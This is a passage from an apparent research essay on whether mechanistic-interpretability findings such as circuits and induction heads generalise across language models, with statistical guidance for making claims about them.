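A researcher also needs the right description of a mechanism in the first model before extending it to a second. Recent work suggests that several incompatible descriptions can pass the same tests.

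Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. These circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each as a set of logic gates, or about 45,500 in total. These totals overstate the disagreement, because they count the same algorithm in different units as separate explanations. Even so, when they tested two different algorithms for XOR, both matched the network perfectly.

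The problem also appears in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". It found two circuits that each solved the task perfectly with the rest of the model switched off. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, about twice what chance would give. However, the second search penalised reusing connections from the first. Choosing a thousand connections out of 32,000 by gradient descent is also a form of training, so the search may have built a route that the intact model doesn't use. Running the same search on a GPT-2 with random weights would show how serious this problem is.

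Circuits with different connections may still do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using either rare or common tokens. Circuits found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa, even though the circuits looked specialised. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits kept at least 99 per cent of their performance.

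*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) also varied the method of analysis and found much less agreement. Mahale ran 15,840 defensible combinations of settings on GPT-2 and the John-and-Mary task, and 7,561 of them returned a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about how the model works. The statements differed in 73 per cent of pairs, and the two most common traced the same behaviour to different parts of the model, one to the early layers and the other to the late layers. The circuits' behaviour also agreed hardly more than chance would predict. The two studies are compatible if a single method tends to find interchangeable circuits but the circuits differ between methods. Two laboratories using different methods could therefore report different mechanisms even for the same model.

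Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation needs to be unique, since one that predicts and controls a model's behaviour may be useful anyway. Prediction and control are a reasonable standard for work on one model, but too weak a standard for extending a finding to another, because two explanations that fit the first model equally well can lead researchers to look for different things in the second.

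### The tests and the failures they catch

The table lists seven tests in the order in which a researcher would run them.

| Test | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| State the level of the match and the range of models | A claim so vague that any result would fit it |
| Fix the measure and the null comparison in advance | A resemblance that the measurement creates |
| Check whether the training target contains the feature | A feature that the researcher put in |
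| Vary seed, architecture, loss and hyperparameters separately | Credit to the task for the effect of another choice |
| Report every run | A lucky success picked from many failures |
| Test the causal role in each model | A feature that is present but unused |
| Predict the result in a model family not yet examined | An account fitted to results already known |

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) suggests five ways in which parts of two models can correspond: they can do the same job, occupy similar positions, appear at the same stage of training, connect to other parts in the same way, or have a similar geometry. Trott treats doing the same job as the minimum. The evidence should cover a range of inputs as well as a range of models. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits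 for variants of the same task and found that each circuit worked on the other's variant in only 43 of 136 pairs.

A null comparison has to match the claim. For example, in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that chose between two capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the answer depended on, and there was no evidence that they carried information about the particular country.

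The random circuits used as a null must also match the discovered circuits in size. In Mahale's pooled results, the discovered circuits looked less consistent than the random ones because the largest random circuits touched every component of the model and so all produced the same statement. Among circuits of equal size, statements from the discovered circuits disagreed in 27 per cent of pairs, compared with 42 per cent for random circuits.

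Varying one choice at a time addresses both of Schaeffer and colleagues' gaps. If a feature survives a change of loss, the original task can't be its only cause. The task also doesn't guarantee a feature that disappears with a new seed or architecture. A researcher who changes the seed and the learning rate together can't tell which one mattered.

### What a few successes can show

If each setting independently has a 1 per cent chance of producing a feature, a researcher who tries 100 settings has a 63 per cent chance of finding it at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the paper describes only the success, readers can't tell this feature from one that appears every time.

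Finding a feature in every network of a small sample is also weak evidence that other networks have it. If a proportion p of networks have the feature, the chance that five independent networks all have it is p⁵. This is below 5 per cent when p is below about 0.55, so five successes out of five support only a rate above about 55 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Supporting a rate above 90 per cent would take 29 successes without a failure.

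Mixed results are even less informative. In the large retraining sweep, one difference-of-Gaussians network beat the best alternatives and its two counterparts failed. One success in three is compatible with any success rate from roughly 1 to 91 per cent (exact two-sided 95 per cent interval).

These calculations assume independent networks. Seeds of one configuration share their architecture, data and settings, so they show how often that configuration produces the feature, but not how often other configurations do. A standard correction estimates how many independent networks a grouped sample is worth:

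n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of networks, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With five architectures and 20 seeds each, n is 100 and m is 20. If all seeds of the same architecture give the same result, ρ is 1 and the 100 networks provide as much evidence as five independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, they provide as much as between nine and ten.

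Trott tracked attention heads that attend to the previous token in 36 Pythia models, with nine seeds at each of four sizes. The curves showing when these heads developed had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. The heads' positions varied much more than their timing. All the models came from one family and were trained on the same data, so these results don't establish whether either pattern holds in other families or with other training data.

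Adding models from other companies helps, but the sample is still not random. Trott points out that research and commercial interests determine which models exist. A confidence interval based on released models therefore doesn't describe a clearly defined population, and future models may differ from all the released ones.

### Induction heads from claim to prediction

Induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, are a good test case because several groups have studied them in many models. The claim being extended must be precise, for example that transformers with at least two layers develop induction heads when trained to predict ordinary text. This claim covers what the heads do, not where they are or how many there are, and it applies only to copying exact tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) found that the heads that copy tokens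 overlap little with those that copy whole concepts.

Induction heads are usually measured with a prefix-matching score. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) give the model a sequence of up to 50 random tokens twice in a row. The score is the average share of attention that goes from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. Using random tokens rules out heads that respond only to common phrases. In eight small open models, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found top scores between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. Because each top score is the best of many heads, the fairest comparison would be with the best head in an untrained model, but the gap is so wide that this would probably change little.

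*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) counts the top-scoring 2 per cent of heads in each model as induction heads. This cut-off works for comparing kinds of head, but it can't show whether a model has induction heads, because even an untrained model has a top-scoring 2 per cent.

The training objective does not specify attention patterns, so nobody built induction heads in directly, but the heads depend on repetition in the data. When Aoyama and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on passages of 16 tokens or fewer, which contain little repetition, no induction heads formed. They then generated text with controlled amounts of repetition. When a tenth of the tokens repeated an earlier one, the heads formed if the token that followed the earlier one also followed the repeat at least 30 per cent of the time, but not if it did so 10 or 20 per cent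 of the time. Reporting these failures narrows the claim to models whose training text contains enough repetition. As with edge filters, researchers can measure this cause in the data.

Aoyama and colleagues also varied batch size and passage length separately and repeated six combinations with three seeds. The heads appeared at nearly the same time with each seed. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) reports that three versions of a model, all trained from the same random starting body, had no induction heads in the same position. When the body came from a model already trained on English, the heads formed in nearly the same positions each time. A finding about a particular head may therefore extend to models that share trained weights, but not to one trained from scratch. None of these experiments replaced next-token prediction with another loss, so they leave the first of Schaeffer and colleagues'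 gaps open.

The causal evidence is less uniform. *Reading Without a Reader* removed the top induction head from each model and compared the damage to copying with the damage from removing random heads. The effect was clear in one OPT model and two Pythia models, but weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family, where other heads may have compensated. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed groups of three or four heads from three larger models and concluded that the heads were necessary for copying in all of them. In OLMo 1B, removing these heads lowered accuracy from 1 per cent to 0.05 per cent, while removing random heads raised it to 2.2 per cent. The drop is in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence because the intact model already failed the test 99 per cent of the time.

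Evidence for a bolder claim, that induction heads drive in-context learning, depends on how researchers measure in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt tested how well 12 models learned a task from ten examples in the prompt. Removing induction heads hurt performance more than removing random heads. But some induction heads also score highly as function-vector heads, which carry a compact summary of the task. When the researchers kept the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters was about as harmful as removing random ones. Another measure compares how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. Induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads by that measure in models above 345 million parameters, so a researcher who hadn't chosen a measure in advance could have reported either result.

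Yin and Steinhardt found that function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for learning from examples in all 12 models they tested, though the difference was small in the smallest model. The models came from only three families (seven from Pythia, four from GPT-2 and one from Llama 2). Three successes in three families support, with 95 per cent confidence, only a success rate above 37 per cent, whereas 12 successes in 12 independent models would support a rate above 78 per cent.

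The last test is prediction. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of training tokens N at which induction heads appear:

N = e^13.26 B^0.63 C^0.38

B is the number of passages in each batch and C is the length of each passage in tokens. For 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens. The formula does not include model size, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

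Part of that correlation is automatic. The observed N is the number of weight updates multiplied by B and C, so it would rise with the prediction even if the number of updates were random. Predicting the number of updates would be a stricter test. Researchers also can't check the formula on the OLMo models, because their earliest public checkpoint comes after about 4 billion tokens. A group about to train a new model family could publish its prediction first and save enough early checkpoints to test it.

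### When a full sweep costs too much

Nobody can afford to train hundreds of frontier models to study one circuit. Even analysing a single large model is expensive, and *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) notes that most circuit discovery has stopped at around 8 billion parameters. Trott argues that a question can be important even if it is hard to investigate, and recommends open families such as Pythia, which come with several seeds and checkpoints. Retraining is the expensive part of the sequence, but researchers can do it at small scale and then run the causal test on the large model without training anything.

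Another way to save money is to show that a small model can stand in for a large one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two models share an interpretation without knowing what it is. The test alters parts of each model that don't matter for the task, then checks whether internal activity differs more between the two models than between altered versions of the same model. On the John-and-Mary task, average agreement was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but 0.13 between the two families. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters could therefore stand in for one with 2.8 billion, but not for GPT-2. The saving is limited because the researchers relied on earlier circuit studies of both families to know which parts didn't matter.

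Automated tools may eventually make it easy to examine every new model directly. Trott argues that researchers would still need a theory to make sense of the similarities and differences they found. But a direct test would be better evidence than any extrapolation for someone deciding whether to trust a particular model.

Researchers who can't complete the sequence can still make narrower claims.

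| Evidence | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| One successful training run | Training can produce the feature |
| A causal test in one model | This model uses the mechanism on inputs like those tested |
| Many seeds of one configuration | This configuration usually produces the feature |
| Causal tests at several sizes in one family | The mechanism persists with size in this family |
| Causal tests in several unrelated families | The mechanism is not peculiar to one family |

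### Fragile features that may still be real

As Dorrell and Whittington argue, fragility does not refute a model of grid cells. It leaves a conditional claim: if the brain has the properties the model needs, this task leads to grid cells. Supporting that claim requires measuring those properties in animals, and the centre-surround target has so far failed that test.

Conditions that researchers can justify without mentioning hexagons are more promising. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that five together may be enough to produce hexagons: non-negative activity, path integration that works the same way everywhere, an exponentially large number of distinguishable positions, built-in error correction, and information spread evenly across cells. Several of these are general properties of neural codes, so a modeller could use them to predict what experimenters will find in a brain area whose cells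 nobody has recorded.

Researchers can check directly whether an AI model has a fragile mechanism. The fragility matters when the developer changes the data, architecture or training procedure, because the next version may solve the same task differently. Anyone who relies on the mechanism, for example to monitor the model, would need to repeat the causal test after each such change.
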